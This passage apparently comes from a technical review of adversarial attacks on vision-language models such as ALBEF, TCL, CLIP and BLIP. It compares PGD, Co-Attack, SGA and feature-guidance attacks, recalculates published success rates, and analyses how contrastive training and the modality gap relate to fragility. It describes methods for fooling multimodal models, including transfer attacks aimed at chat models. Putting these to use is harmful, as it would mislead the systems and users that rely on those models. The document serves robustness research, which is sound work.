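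Ren and colleagues simplify SGA instead. They choose which word to replace by comparing the caption with the image, rather than only with the original caption. Before altering the image, they also drop words that have little to do with it, which might include "owner" for a photo of a dog playing with a ball. They leave out SGA's third step. Their attack's transfer success on Flickr30K was 8 to 15 points higher than that of the strongest earlier attack, and it took about 36% of the time.

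Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*, use a longer process that alternates between caption and image five times, with ten PGD steps in each round. Like FGA, their attack moves the image towards wrong captions, but it picks 20 of them at random. Success on other models was slightly lower when they used the 20 most similar ones instead. The nearest wrong caption is a good target in the source model, but it may not be the nearest in another model.

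Results from some later papers are hard to compare with earlier ones because the perturbation budget ε rises from 2/255 to 8/255. At the larger budget, SGA attacks built on ALBEF succeed against TCL 88% of the time in text retrieval, compared with 45% in the original SGA paper.

Attacks are now also tested on chat models. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) tries to remove the part of a perturbation that reflects only the source model's biases, and tests the result on models such as Qwen2-VL as well as on the older retrieval models. Li, Xu and colleagues include GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 among their targets, but they still use ALBEF as the source model for those attacks.

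## How do the four models compare when the attacker has full access?

An attacker with full access to the weights can make ALBEF, TCL and CLIP answer wrongly on almost every photo, using changes too small to see. The models differ more under weaker attacks. At the usual budget, plain PGD turns about half of ALBEF's correct answers wrong, but more than four-fifths of those from CLIP's ResNet version. However, their ranking depends on which embedding the attacker targets, which dataset the test uses and how the success rate is defined.

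### The first comparison

Zhang and colleagues published the first comparison in 2022. For text retrieval on Flickr30K, their image attacks had a success rate of 48.7% on ALBEF and 56.2% on the CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 encoder. When they altered both the image and the caption, the rates were almost equal, at 64.8% and 64.0%. Both models use a ViT-B/16 to encode images, so they concluded that the difference in pretraining objectives had "no significant impact" on robustness.

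However, these percentages appear to be percentage-point drops in R@1, not shares of the correct answers. Zheng and colleagues later ran the caption attack on ALBEF and reported that R@1 fell from 95.9 to 85.8. This drop of 10.1 points exactly matches the "success rate" that Zhang and colleagues gave for the attack.

The COCO results also suggest that the reported figures are drops in points rather than success rates. For the image attack on CLIP, the figure rises from 41.3 at R@1 to 52.7 at R@10. A success rate would normally fall, because it is harder to push the right caption out of the top ten than out of first place. A drop in points can grow because CLIP's clean score on COCO is higher at R@10 (84.4) than at R@1 (52.4), which leaves more points to lose.

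The definition matters because CLIP has fewer correct answers to begin with. Dividing each drop by the clean R@1 from Zheng and colleagues gives the share of correct answers lost:

$$\text{ALBEF: } \frac{48.7}{95.9} = 51\%, \qquad \text{CLIP (ViT-B/16): } \frac{56.2}{81.5} = 69\%$$

These two percentages were recalculated and do not appear in either paper. They are close to the 52.45% and 70.92% that Lu and colleagues found with the same kind of attack. Their rates are percentages of the originally correct answers, as the arithmetic confirms. Flickr30K's test set has 1,000 photos, so an R@1 of 81.5 means 815 correct answers, and 578 out of 815 is 70.92%.

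By the same arithmetic, CLIP's ResNet-101 version almost certainly had a clean R@1 of 78.3. The success rates that Lu and colleagues report against it for PGD, BERT-Attack and Co-Attack all match whole numbers of photos out of 783. For example, 677 out of 783 is 86.46%.

| Model | What the attacker alters | Clean R@1 | Drop in points (2022) | Drop as a share of clean R@1 (recalculated) | Success rate in the 2023 SGA paper |
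|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | Image | 95.9 | 48.7 | 51% | 52% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | Image | 81.5 | 56.2 | 69% | 71% |
| CLIP, ResNet-101 | Image | 78.3 | 63.3 | 81% | 86% |
| ALBEF | Image and caption | 95.9 | 64.8 | 68% | 66% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | Image and caption | 81.5 | 64.0 | 79% | 80% |
| CLIP, ResNet-101 | Image and caption | 78.3 | 70.5 | 90% | 91% |

Most of the recalculated shares are slightly too low because a drop in R@1 is a net figure. Each photo that the model got wrong before the attack and right afterwards cancels out one that the attack caused it to get wrong.

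After the recalculation, ALBEF and CLIP no longer look equally robust. When the attacker alters both inputs, ALBEF loses about two-thirds of its correct answers and CLIP nearly four-fifths. The data therefore don't support concluding that the objectives make no difference, but they also don't show that ALBEF's objectives make it more robust, because the two models differ in many other ways.

### Five attacks on ALBEF, TCL and CLIP

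Lu and colleagues ran five attacks on the same four networks at the usual budgets. The table gives each attack's white-box success rates on Flickr30K, first for text retrieval and then for image retrieval.

| Attack | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | CLIP, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (image only) | 52% / 59% | 78% / 79% | 71% / 79% | 86% / 92% |
| BERT-Attack (caption only) | 12% / 27% | 15% / 29% | 28% / 39% | 30% / 40% |
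| PGD and BERT-Attack, run separately | 66% / 74% | 85% / 86% | 80% / 87% | 91% / 95% |
| Co-Attack | 77% / 84% | 78% / 86% | 93% / 96% | 95% / 97% |
| SGA | 97% / 97% | 98% / 99% | 99% / 99% | 99% / 99% |

Under PGD, ALBEF does best by a wide margin. It keeps 456 of its 959 correct answers in text retrieval, while CLIP's ViT version keeps 237 of 815, TCL 210 of 949 and CLIP's ResNet version 106 of 783. A fusion encoder alone can't explain ALBEF's robustness to this attack, because TCL also has one and does worse than CLIP's ViT version, which has none.

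Co-Attack gives different results, with ALBEF and TCL almost level and both well below CLIP. Part of the reason is that the attack differs between models. It targets the fused embedding in ALBEF and TCL, but CLIP has only separate image and text embeddings to attack. On TCL, Co-Attack does worse than PGD and BERT-Attack run separately, although coordinating the image and text changes is meant to make the attack stronger.

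### The order depends on the target and the dataset

The PGD results in the table come from attacks on the image's [CLS] embedding. When Lu and colleagues attacked the full sequence of image embeddings, ALBEF became more vulnerable than TCL. The success rate in text retrieval rose from 52% to 62% on ALBEF and fell from 78% to 45% on TCL. When they attacked the fused embedding, TCL was again more vulnerable.

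The ranking of ALBEF and TCL also swaps in visual entailment, which Zhang and colleagues tested using only pairs in which the photo supports the statement. Image attacks on the [CLS] embedding scored 25.5 on ALBEF and 29.8 on TCL, but attacks on the full sequence scored 31.8 and 19.0. A real attacker would try both targets and keep the better one. For text retrieval on Flickr30K, this attacker would succeed 62% of the time on ALBEF and 78% on TCL, a smaller gap than the one in the table.

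The results on COCO are harder to explain, because ALBEF goes from being the most resistant model to being tied for the least resistant. Lu and colleagues report PGD success rates of 77% on ALBEF, 60% on TCL, 55% on CLIP's ViT version and 77% on its ResNet version.

Two other papers disagree with this. On COCO, the drops that Zhang and colleagues reported equal 63% of clean R@1 for ALBEF and 79% for CLIP's ViT version. The scores that Zheng and colleagues published give drops of 61% and 79%. In both papers, ALBEF therefore loses a smaller share of its clean score than CLIP does, as on Flickr30K.

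Lu and colleagues may have attacked the full sequence instead of [CLS] on COCO. Zhang and colleagues' figure for ALBEF in that setting is 75%, close to the 77%. A full-sequence attack would also explain why TCL looks stronger than ALBEF. But this is a guess, and the rankings on COCO remain uncertain.

### Stronger attacks remove most of the differences

Measured by R@1, PGD's success rates in text retrieval range from 52% to 86%, while SGA's range from 97.2% to 99.2%. SGA's rates are also high and close together on a measure that is harder to damage. If success means pushing every correct caption out of the top ten, SGA's rates are between 92% and 95% on all four networks, while PGD's range from 30% on ALBEF to 61% on CLIP's ResNet version.

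SGA alters captions as well as images, which could explain its success. The feature guidance attack from Zheng and colleagues is a cleaner test because it can alter the image alone, within the same perturbation budget. The table shows text-retrieval R@1 after this attack.

| Image attack | ALBEF, Flickr30K | CLIP ViT, Flickr30K | ALBEF, COCO | CLIP ViT, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9 | 81.5 | 77.6 | 52.4 |
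| Feature deviation, 10 steps | 47.4 | 25.6 | 30.3 | 10.8 |
| Feature guidance, 1 step | 38.0 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 14.5 |
| Feature guidance, 10 steps | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

On Flickr30K, the deviation attack removes 51% of ALBEF's R@1 and 69% of CLIP's, a gap of 18 points. With one step of guidance, ALBEF loses 60% and CLIP loses 66%. With ten steps, ALBEF loses 99% and CLIP loses 100%. The three attacks use the same models, photos and budget, and differ only in their loss function and number of steps.

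One step of guidance does more damage than ten steps of deviation on ALBEF, but slightly less on CLIP. The deviation attack is therefore less suited to ALBEF than to CLIP, which explains part of ALBEF's apparent advantage.

This matters because robustness depends on the best possible attack. Let A(ε) be a model's robust accuracy, the share of photos that it gets right under every perturbation within the budget ε. Any particular attack tries only a few of those perturbations, so the accuracy it leaves behind can only be an upper limit:

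$$A(\epsilon) \le \text{accuracy that remains after an attack with budget } \epsilon$$

The deviation attack shows that robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 2/255 is at most 47.4% for ALBEF and 25.6% for CLIP. These upper bounds don't establish that ALBEF is more robust, because its true robust accuracy could be anywhere below 47.4%. The guidance attack lowers the bounds to 0.7% for ALBEF and 0.0% for CLIP, so neither model has meaningful robustness to compare at this budget.

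The models might still differ at smaller budgets. Zheng and colleagues varied the budget for BEiT-3, a different fused model, with ten steps of guidance. R@1 for text retrieval was 20.3 at 0.5/255, 1.0 at 1/255 and 0.0 at 2/255. If ALBEF, TCL and CLIP behave similarly, a fair comparison would need a strong attack at budgets below 1/255. The three papers compare the models only at 2/255, where a strong attack leaves too little retrieval accuracy to show differences between them.

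A ranking under a weak attack shows how much that low-compute attack achieves, which would matter to someone who expects that attack and no better one. But published attacks already do much better with only ten gradient steps.

### Caption attacks give the most consistent order

ALBEF resists BERT-Attack best, followed by TCL, CLIP's ViT version and CLIP's ResNet version. The order is the same on both datasets and in both directions of retrieval. On COCO, the attack's success rates in text retrieval are 24%, 39%, 45% and 54%, respectively.

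On Flickr30K, the fused models are also less vulnerable than CLIP whichever embedding the attacker targets. Lu and colleagues tried four targets on each fused model. In text retrieval, the most damaging target gave a success rate of 15% on ALBEF and 18% on TCL, well below CLIP's 28%.

This is better evidence of a real difference than the PGD results, but BERT-Attack tries only ten replacements for one word, so a wider search might close the gap. The replacements also come from BERT, and ALBEF's text encoder started from BERT's weights. They may therefore stay close to the original word in ALBEF's embeddings, whereas CLIP's text encoder was trained from scratch. If so, the attack is weaker against ALBEF and TCL, and replacements from another source would show a smaller difference.

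Some altered captions no longer describe the photo, so CLIP's higher rate could also partly reflect sensitivity to real changes in meaning. None of these papers separates that sensitivity from adversarial vulnerability.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

The two versions of CLIP are the most closely matched pair of models in these tests. They have the same pretraining data, contrastive loss and image size, and neither has a second ranking stage or was fine-tuned on the captions. They differ mainly in their image encoders, which are a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-101.

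The ViT version of CLIP resists PGD better than the ResNet version. On Flickr30K, the attack's success rate is 71% on the ViT and 86% on the ResNet for text retrieval, and 79% and 92% for image retrieval. Zhang and colleagues also found the ViT more robust to image attacks, but found no clear difference for caption attacks, which fits because those don't involve the image encoder. Both groups concluded that vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, at least as image encoders for CLIP.

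That conclusion has the same weakness as the comparison between ALBEF and CLIP, since SGA succeeds 99% of the time on both versions. It is also based on only one network of each kind. The ResNet was slightly less accurate before the attack, so some of its correct answers may have had narrower margins and been easier to overturn.

Under PGD, changing only CLIP's image encoder shifts the success rate by about 16 points, nearly as much as the 18-point difference between ALBEF and CLIP's ViT version. A comparison of pretraining objectives would therefore need the same image encoder in every model, or the encoder could account for most of the gap.

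### Where BLIP fits

None of the white-box retrieval tests above include BLIP. *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests it alongside ALBEF and TCL. The paper evaluates a defence, but also reports results for the undefended models.

Tian and colleagues' main tests use targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks a wrong caption in advance and only that caption counts as a success. In an untargeted attack on the photo of the bus, any wrong caption that ranked first would count. They matched each photo with the caption of a different photo, then averaged how often that match ranked first and how often it ranked in the top five.

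The evaluation used three versions of the attack: PGD, APGD, which adjusts its step size as it goes, and APGD with function words, such as "the" and "of", masked out of the text during the attack. The table averages their results over the two directions of retrieval on Flickr30K.

| Model | Budget | PGD | APGD | APGD with function words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 2/255 | 2% | 15% | 62% |
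| TCL | 2/255 | 7% | 68% | 64% |
| BLIP | 2/255 | 18% | 62% | 47% |
| ALBEF | 4/255 | 8% | 16% | 79% |
| TCL | 4/255 | 34% | 80% | 77% |
| BLIP | 4/255 | 64% | 86% | 71% |

The ranking of the models changes with the attack. BLIP is the most fragile of the three under PGD but the least fragile under the masked attack. Under APGD at 2/255, TCL is the most fragile.

ALBEF's results under APGD look especially doubtful as evidence of robustness. Doubling the budget should make a working attack clearly stronger, but the success rate rises only from 15% to 16%. Masking a few common words in the text then raises it to 79%, so ALBEF was already vulnerable and APGD had got stuck.

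The BLIP figures are also inconsistent. For one direction of retrieval, APGD's success rate at 2/255 is 63% in the main results but averages about 78% in the detailed results in the appendix. With the higher figure, BLIP would be about level with TCL.

These rates can't be compared with the earlier ones because a targeted attack is much harder. In the same paper, untargeted PGD attacks at 2/255 succeeded 79% of the time on ALBEF and 82% on BLIP in one direction of retrieval, and 85% and 90% in the other. The targeted version succeeded only 2% of the time on ALBEF.

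Even the untargeted success rates from Tian and colleagues can't be compared directly with those from Lu and colleagues, because the attacks differ in strength. On ALBEF, Tian and colleagues' PGD turns 79% of correct answers wrong, while the earlier paper's turns 52% wrong. BLIP's 82% in the later paper therefore doesn't show that it is weaker than CLIP, at 71% in the earlier one. BLIP can be fairly compared only with ALBEF in the same test, where BLIP does slightly worse. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, the attack succeeds at least 96% of the time on both models, so that difference nearly disappears too.

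Universal perturbations, which are harder to make than ordinary ones, are another way to compare BLIP with ALBEF. *One Perturbation is Enough* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) first tried older methods from image classification on the two models, with poor results. Methods that train a neural network to generate the perturbation consistently did better than those that optimise it directly. Fang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the methods focusing only on images, and their own attack also uses captions to guide the generator. Here too, a low success rate can mean a weak attack rather than a robust model.

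### What else differs between the models

Even a perfect attack would not show which part of a model makes it more or less robust, because the models tested differ in at least five ways besides their training objectives and whether they use a fusion encoder.

CLIP's pretraining used far more image-text pairs than ALBEF's or TCL's. If more data makes a model more robust, this gives CLIP an advantage, yet ALBEF still does better under PGD. ALBEF also had more data than TCL in the tests by Lu and colleagues. The attack success rates fit 959 correct answers for ALBEF and 949 for TCL, which match the clean scores of the ALBEF version trained on 14 million images and the TCL version trained on 4 million. ALBEF's advantage over TCL could therefore come partly from seeing over three times as many images.

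Tian and colleagues list 14 million images for both models, but their TCL also has a clean R@1 of 94.9, which is the score of the version trained on 4 million images.

**Image size.** The larger images of ALBEF and TCL give an attacker 2.9 times as many values to change as CLIP's do. How much this helps depends on the network. For a score that depends linearly on the pixels, with weight $w_i$ on pixel value i, the largest possible change is

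$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_i w_i\,\delta_i = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

If the network averages over the extra pixels, each weight shrinks by a factor of 2.9 and the total stays the same. If each weight shrinks only by the square root of 2.9, the total grows by a factor of 1.7. Real networks are not linear, but the calculation suggests that larger images give the attacker at most a moderate advantage. Any such advantage would make the fused models look more fragile, so it could explain some of TCL's weakness relative to CLIP, but not why ALBEF does better than CLIP under PGD.

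The ALBEF and TCL versions in these tests were fine-tuned for retrieval, while CLIP was only pretrained. Fine-tuning probably widens the gap in score between the right caption and the best wrong one, so an attacker has to move the embedding further. The attack success rate includes photos that CLIP matched correctly by only a small margin, which makes CLIP look more fragile.

The results on COCO suggest that such margins matter. COCO's test set has 5,000 photos, five times as many as Flickr30K's, so there are many more wrong captions close to the right one. Zheng and colleagues found that the loss of R@1 from the deviation attack rises from 51% on Flickr30K to 61% on COCO for ALBEF, and from 69% to 79% for CLIP. The attack budget is the same on both datasets, but retrieval is harder on COCO. Most of the gap between ALBEF and CLIP could have a similar cause, since retrieval is also harder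 without fine-tuning.

Re-ranking can make fused models look more robust when the attacker targets only the separate encoders, because the fusion encoder may still find the right caption when it reorders the shortlist. Unlike the other differences, this is a real property of how these models retrieve, but an attacker with full access has no reason to ignore the fusion encoder.

ALBEF's encoders started from pretrained weights, while CLIP's started from random ones. This probably helps ALBEF against a BERT-based attack on captions, but it could help or hurt against attacks on images.

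All five differences affect the comparison between ALBEF and CLIP. Fine-tuning and re-ranking favour ALBEF, while image size and probably the amount of data favour CLIP. Without tests that change one difference at a time, their effects can't be separated from that of the training objective. ALBEF and TCL differ mainly in training method and amount of data.

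## Does the pretraining objective change how fragile a model is?

The pretraining objective may affect how fragile a model is, but attacks on the four models don't settle the question. Comparing ALBEF with TCL comes closest to a fair test, but which of them is more fragile depends on the task and on the embedding the attacker targets. Better-controlled experiments on image classifiers link one form of contrastive training to fragility. However, training on captions works differently, so the result may not apply to CLIP or ALBEF.

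### ALBEF against TCL

ALBEF and TCL share an architecture, so it can't explain a difference in their fragility. Their training differs mainly in that TCL has two extra contrastive losses. TCL is more fragile under most retrieval attacks. For example, PGD on the image's [CLS] embedding overturns 78% of TCL's correct answers and 52% of ALBEF's.

However, ALBEF also had far more pretraining data than TCL in those tests, so either TCL's extra losses or its smaller dataset could explain its weakness.

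The order is reversed on visual entailment, where Zhang and colleagues found that ALBEF was more fragile than TCL under all seven attacks they ran, by between 1.3 and 6.3 percentage points. Co-Attack, for example, succeeded 79.3% of the time on ALBEF and 76.4% on TCL. The attacks targeted the scores that the model gives to each answer, so the result doesn't depend on a choice between embeddings.

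Zhang and colleagues don't say how much pretraining data ALBEF and TCL had in this test. Clean accuracy on visual entailment is 80.3% for ALBEF with the smaller pretraining set, 80.9% for ALBEF with the larger one, and 80.3% for TCL, but the attack results don't include the clean scores that would identify which ALBEF was tested. If ALBEF had more data than TCL here too, the extra data didn't protect it.

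The difference is small, and other things could have caused it. There was only one trained copy of each model, so the gap may be partly chance. The test also used only pairs whose right answer was "entailment", so a model that leans towards that answer would look more robust. Li and colleagues warn in the ALBEF paper that the dataset's test labels are noisy.

Of the attacks that target embeddings rather than answer scores, half succeed more often against ALBEF and half against TCL. The table gives the success rates that Zhang and colleagues report for visual entailment, with ALBEF first and TCL second.

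| What the attacker alters | Separate embeddings, [CLS] | Separate embeddings, full sequence | Fused embedding, [CLS] | Fused embedding, full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 26.7 / 28.3 | 20.7 / 27.2 | 34.4 / 37.0 | 33.2 / 37.2 |
| Image | 25.5 / 29.8 | 31.8 / 19.0 | 39.5 / 32.3 | 42.3 / 32.9 |
| Both | 39.0 / 42.4 | 39.5 / 36.6 | 50.9 / 48.9 | 52.7 / 49.9 |

TCL is more fragile in six of the twelve settings and ALBEF in the other six. TCL does worse under every caption attack and when an image attack targets the separate [CLS] embedding. ALBEF does worse when an image attack targets the full sequence or the fused embedding. An attacker who tried every setting would do slightly better against ALBEF.

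This pattern might come from TCL's extra losses, which act on the separate encoders, mostly on their [CLS] embeddings. One of these losses trains the image's [CLS] embedding to match its patch embeddings. An attack that moves TCL's [CLS] embedding may therefore also move the patch embeddings, which the fusion encoder relies on when it re-ranks captions. ALBEF's patch embeddings may move less. That would explain why attacks on [CLS] hurt TCL more in retrieval, but these papers don't test it.

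TCL's stronger image alterations are another possible cause, although random colour changes and blur are more likely to make an encoder stable than fragile. Yang and colleagues trained versions that separate the effect of these alterations from that of the within-modality loss. The loss produced almost all of the gain in zero-shot text retrieval on Flickr30K, and the stronger alterations added only 0.1 points of R@1. But these tests measured accuracy on clean images, so it remains unknown which change affects robustness.

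### Does contrastive training make image classifiers fragile?

A more direct test of contrastive learning uses models that process only images. In *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) trained the same network, a ResNet-50, in three ways on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

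One version learned to predict class labels with a cross-entropy loss. Another used a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together images of the same class and pushes apart images of different classes. The third used no labels and learned to match two altered copies of the same photo while pushing every other photo away. All three trained for 1,000 epochs with nearly the same image alterations, and the results are averages over five runs.

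| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, FGSM at 8/255 | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack at 1/255 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, cross-entropy | 95.4 | 29.6 | 18.6 | 74.9 | 13.6 |
| Labels, contrastive | 95.5 | 38.8 | 24.3 | 76.3 | 11.9 |
| No labels, contrastive | 92.7 | 26.8 | 13.7 | 68.9 | 8.7 |

The numbers are accuracies in percent. FGSM takes a single gradient step, while AutoAttack combines four stronger attacks. The network trained without labels is the most fragile in every column, and its lower clean accuracy doesn't explain this. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack removes 85% of its clean accuracy, compared with 81% for cross-entropy and 75% for the supervised contrastive loss.

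The most robust network on CIFAR-10 also had a contrastive loss, so such a loss is not enough to make a network fragile. Gupta and colleagues blame false negatives, pairs that the loss pushes apart although they belong together. Without labels, the loss treats photos of two different horses as a mismatch, just like a horse and a lorry. Pushing every photo away from every other spreads them evenly over the embedding space. Some horses end up close to the lorries, where a small change to the pixels is enough to move them across the boundary between the two classes.

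To check this, they compared the average distance between images of different classes with the average distance between images of the same class. The ratio was 1.98 for the supervised contrastive network and 1.19 for the one trained without labels.

Their theoretical argument for the low ratio is loose. It divides the surface of a sphere among N images and C classes, and treats N/C as a ratio of distances when it is really a ratio of areas. On a surface with n dimensions, distance grows roughly as the nth root of area:

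$$\frac{\text{distance between classes}}{\text{distance within a class}} \approx \left(\frac{N}{C}\right)^{1/n}$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10 classes, so N/C is 5,000. If n is 127, the ratio of distances is only about 1.07, which means that an even spread barely separates the classes. This estimate is crude, but it supports their conclusion.

The best evidence that false negatives contribute to this fragility comes from changing the loss. Gupta and colleagues stopped pushing apart pairs that the network already represented as very similar, since those were probably false negatives. They lowered the similarity threshold from 0.99 to 0.7 as the network improved. Without any training on attacked images, accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, closing more than half of the gap to the supervised contrastive network's 24.3%.

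They also tested existing ImageNet models, including several with a ViT-B/16, the type of image encoder in ALBEF and TCL. Under PGD at 0.25/255, an eighth of the usual budget for attacks on retrieval, the supervised model's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 59.6%. MoCo v3, a contrastive model trained without labels, fell from 76.7% to 39.9%. DINO, which also learns without labels but doesn't push the representations of different images apart, fell from 78.0% to 58.0%, about as little as the supervised model.

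At 1/255, however, DINO kept only 14.1%, compared with 27.5% for the supervised model and 2.4% for MoCo v3. False negatives may therefore explain only part of the fragility. These models also differ in training recipe, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one on CIFAR.

Strong attacks also hide the differences between training methods here. On CIFAR-10, PGD at 8/255 lowered accuracy to zero whether the network was trained with or without labels. The training method changes how large a perturbation the network can withstand, but that size is small in every case.

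### Captions and labels

If false negatives are the problem, CLIP's fragility depends on whether captions work like labels, and in some ways they do. CLIP's loss pulls each image towards its own caption and never compares two images directly. Two photos with nearly the same caption therefore move towards nearly the same point, much as two photos with the same label would.

False negatives are probably also rarer than in CIFAR-10, where about a tenth of the other images belong to the same class. CLIP's training set has 400 million pairs, with at most 20,000 for any query term. If each query term counts as a class, the expected number of other images from the same class in a batch is at most

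$$32{,}768 \times \frac{20{,}000}{400{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.6$$

Real classes are broader than this, because many query terms could return photos of dogs. Captions are also more specific than labels. "A dog on a beach" and "a terrier asleep on a sofa" both describe dogs, but the loss treats each caption as wrong for the other's photo.

ALBEF reduces this problem by using momentum distillation to soften the penalty for plausible captions during pretraining, and by counting all of a photo's captions as correct during fine-tuning for retrieval. TCL's published loss has no such soft targets. It also trains the model to match two altered copies of a photo and treat up to 65,536 other images as mismatches, which closely resembles the label-free training in the CIFAR experiments. Yang and colleagues added this loss partly to spread the embeddings evenly, and Gupta and colleagues blame that even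 spread for fragility.

By that reasoning, TCL should be more fragile than ALBEF, and results from attacks on the [CLS] embeddings are consistent with this. But the explanation doesn't fit retrieval well. An even spread thins the margins between classes because images of the same class move apart. In retrieval, each photo has its own captions and is in effect its own class, so moving photos apart should make them harder to confuse. False negatives could therefore make CLIP fragile in classification but not in retrieval, which most of the attacks on these four models test.

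### Why the contrastive loss leaves a gap

In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) connect the contrastive loss to robustness through a different property of the embeddings, called the modality gap. CLIP's images and captions occupy two separate regions of the shared space, although training pulls each image towards its caption. Researchers usually measure the gap between these regions as the vector from the average image embedding to the average caption embedding.

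The loss can be close to zero despite the gap, because it depends only on how much closer an image is to its own caption than to the others. In the softmax, adding the same amount to all of an image's similarities changes nothing:

$$\frac{e^{(s_{ii}+b)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(s_{ij}+b)/\tau}} = \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

This shows that a gap can survive training, but not why training fails to close it. For that, Chowers and colleagues treat the embeddings as points that gradient descent moves directly. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of image i and $c_i$ for that of its caption. With the softmax probabilities $p^{\text{i2t}}$ and $p^{\text{t2i}}$ from the contrastive loss, each step moves the caption in the direction

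$$(u_i - c_i) - \sum_k \frac{p^{\text{i2t}}_{ki} + p^{\text{t2i}}_{ki}}{2}\,(u_k - c_i)$$

The first term pulls the caption towards its own image, while the sum pushes it away from all the images, most strongly from those that match it best.

Now suppose there is a direction in which all images have the same coordinate a and all captions have the same coordinate b. Every difference $u_k - c_i$ then has the component a − b in that direction. For each caption, the probabilities $p^{\text{t2i}}_{ki}$ add up to one over the images. Let $S_i$ be the sum of $p^{\text{i2t}}_{ki}$ over the images, which is the total probability that all the images give to caption i. The step in this direction is

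$$(a-b)\left[1 - \frac{S_i + 1}{2}\right] = (a-b)\,\frac{1-S_i}{2}$$

If $S_i$ is 1, the pull and the push cancel and the caption doesn't move across the gap. Late in training, $S_i$ is close to 1 because the model assigns almost all of each image's probability to its own caption.

The earlier example with photos of a dog, a bus and a bowl of soup shows how small the remaining force is. The probabilities from the three photos add up to 1.04 for the dog caption, 1.01 for the bus caption and 0.95 for the soup caption. The soup caption therefore moves towards the images with 2.6% of the strength of the attraction alone, while the dog caption moves away with 2.0% and the bus caption with 0.6%. These movements always average zero, because each image's probabilities add up to one and the sums $S_i$ must therefore average one.

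The calculation assumes that all embeddings of a modality have the same position along the gap. Chowers and colleagues prove that early training tends to produce this if images and captions start as two tight, distant clusters. Captions on the near side of their cluster match all the images slightly better, so $S_i$ is above 1 and they move away from the images, while captions on the far side move toward them. This continues until all captions have the same position along the gap, and the same happens to the images. After that, training aligns images and captions in every other direction and leaves the gap unchanged.

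This is also why the gap is "orthogonal" to the embeddings. It is perpendicular to the difference between any two captions or any two images, because neither group varies in that direction any more.

CLIP does start from tight clusters. Over 50 random initialisations of a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 encoder, Chowers and colleagues found that the distance between the modalities was much larger than the distances within them. The proof still simplifies training a great deal, because it lets each embedding move independently, which a real network can't do. In Chowers and colleagues' own simulations, some starting conditions led to complete alignment, with no gap. ALBEF's encoders start from pretrained weights, so the assumption that embeddings start in tight clusters would need a separate check there.

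### Why closing the gap helps against noise

Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the positions of an image's correct caption and a wrong one, and let $u$ be the image's position relative to their midpoint. The image is closer to the correct caption whenever $w \cdot u$ is positive, where $w = c_1 - c_2$.

Now add random noise to the caption embeddings, with standard deviation σ in each dimension, and keep their midpoint fixed. The difference w becomes w + η, where η has variance 2σ² in each dimension. The score that decides the answer becomes

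$$(w+\eta)\cdot u = w\cdot u + \eta\cdot u, \qquad \text{Var}(\eta\cdot u) = 2\sigma^2\,\|u\|^2$$

The farther the image is from the captions, the more the noise matters. For normally distributed noise, the chance that the answer changes is

$$P(\text{change}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{w\cdot u}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\|u\|}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Closing the gap brings the image nearer, so ‖u‖ shrinks. But the gap is perpendicular to w, so $w \cdot u$ stays the same, and the answer becomes steadier.

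For example, suppose the captions are 0.6 apart and σ is 0.05. From their midpoint, the image is 0.1 toward the correct caption, 0.8 across the gap, and 0.4 in a third direction that represents details neither caption mentions.

| Remaining gap | Distance ‖u‖ | Chance that noise changes the answer | Distance from the image to the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 17% | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 7% | 0.1 |
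| 0 | 0.41 | 2% | 0.1 |

Without noise, closing the gap costs nothing. If every caption moves by the same vector v, perpendicular to the differences between captions, the squared distance from an image u to a caption c changes by

$$\|u-(c+v)\|^2 - \|u-c\|^2 = \|v\|^2 - 2\,v\cdot u + 2\,v\cdot c$$

Since $v \cdot c$ is the same for all captions, every distance changes by the same amount and the ranking stays as it was.

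However, the benefit depends on ranking by distance. If a system ranks captions by their plain dot product with the image, moving all the captions together adds the same number to every score, so the ranking doesn't change, with or without noise.

The gap is only approximately perpendicular to the captions in real models, so Chowers and colleagues remove the part of the gap vector that lies along the captions' main directions of variation, then shift the captions by the remainder. The method needs no retraining. They applied it to CLIP and similar models from OpenCLIP, an open-source library, in zero-shot classification and multiple-choice questions about images.

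With Gaussian noise on the text embeddings, answers became steadily more consistent as the gap closed and less consistent as it widened. Clean accuracy stayed the same. Other kinds of random noise gave similar results, provided they were independent across dimensions. Consistency also improved when the embeddings were quantised, or rounded to save storage.

Rewording a caption template can lower a model's accuracy by more than 6%, even if the meaning stays the same. On the multiple-choice questions, closing the gap raised accuracy on rephrased text, again without lowering clean accuracy.

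The theory doesn't explain this improvement well. Rephrasing moves the embeddings in related ways, mostly within the space that captions already occupy. If the noise stayed entirely within that space, a shift perpendicular to it couldn't change the ranking, so the gain must come from some part of the noise or the shift that doesn't fit the theory's assumptions.

### Noise on embeddings is different from an attack on pixels

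None of these experiments uses optimised changes to pixels, and closing the gap probably wouldn't help against them, because the proof that the ranking stays the same applies to any image embedding, including that of an attacked image. If an altered photo of a bus is closest to the soup caption before the captions move, it is still closest to that caption afterwards.

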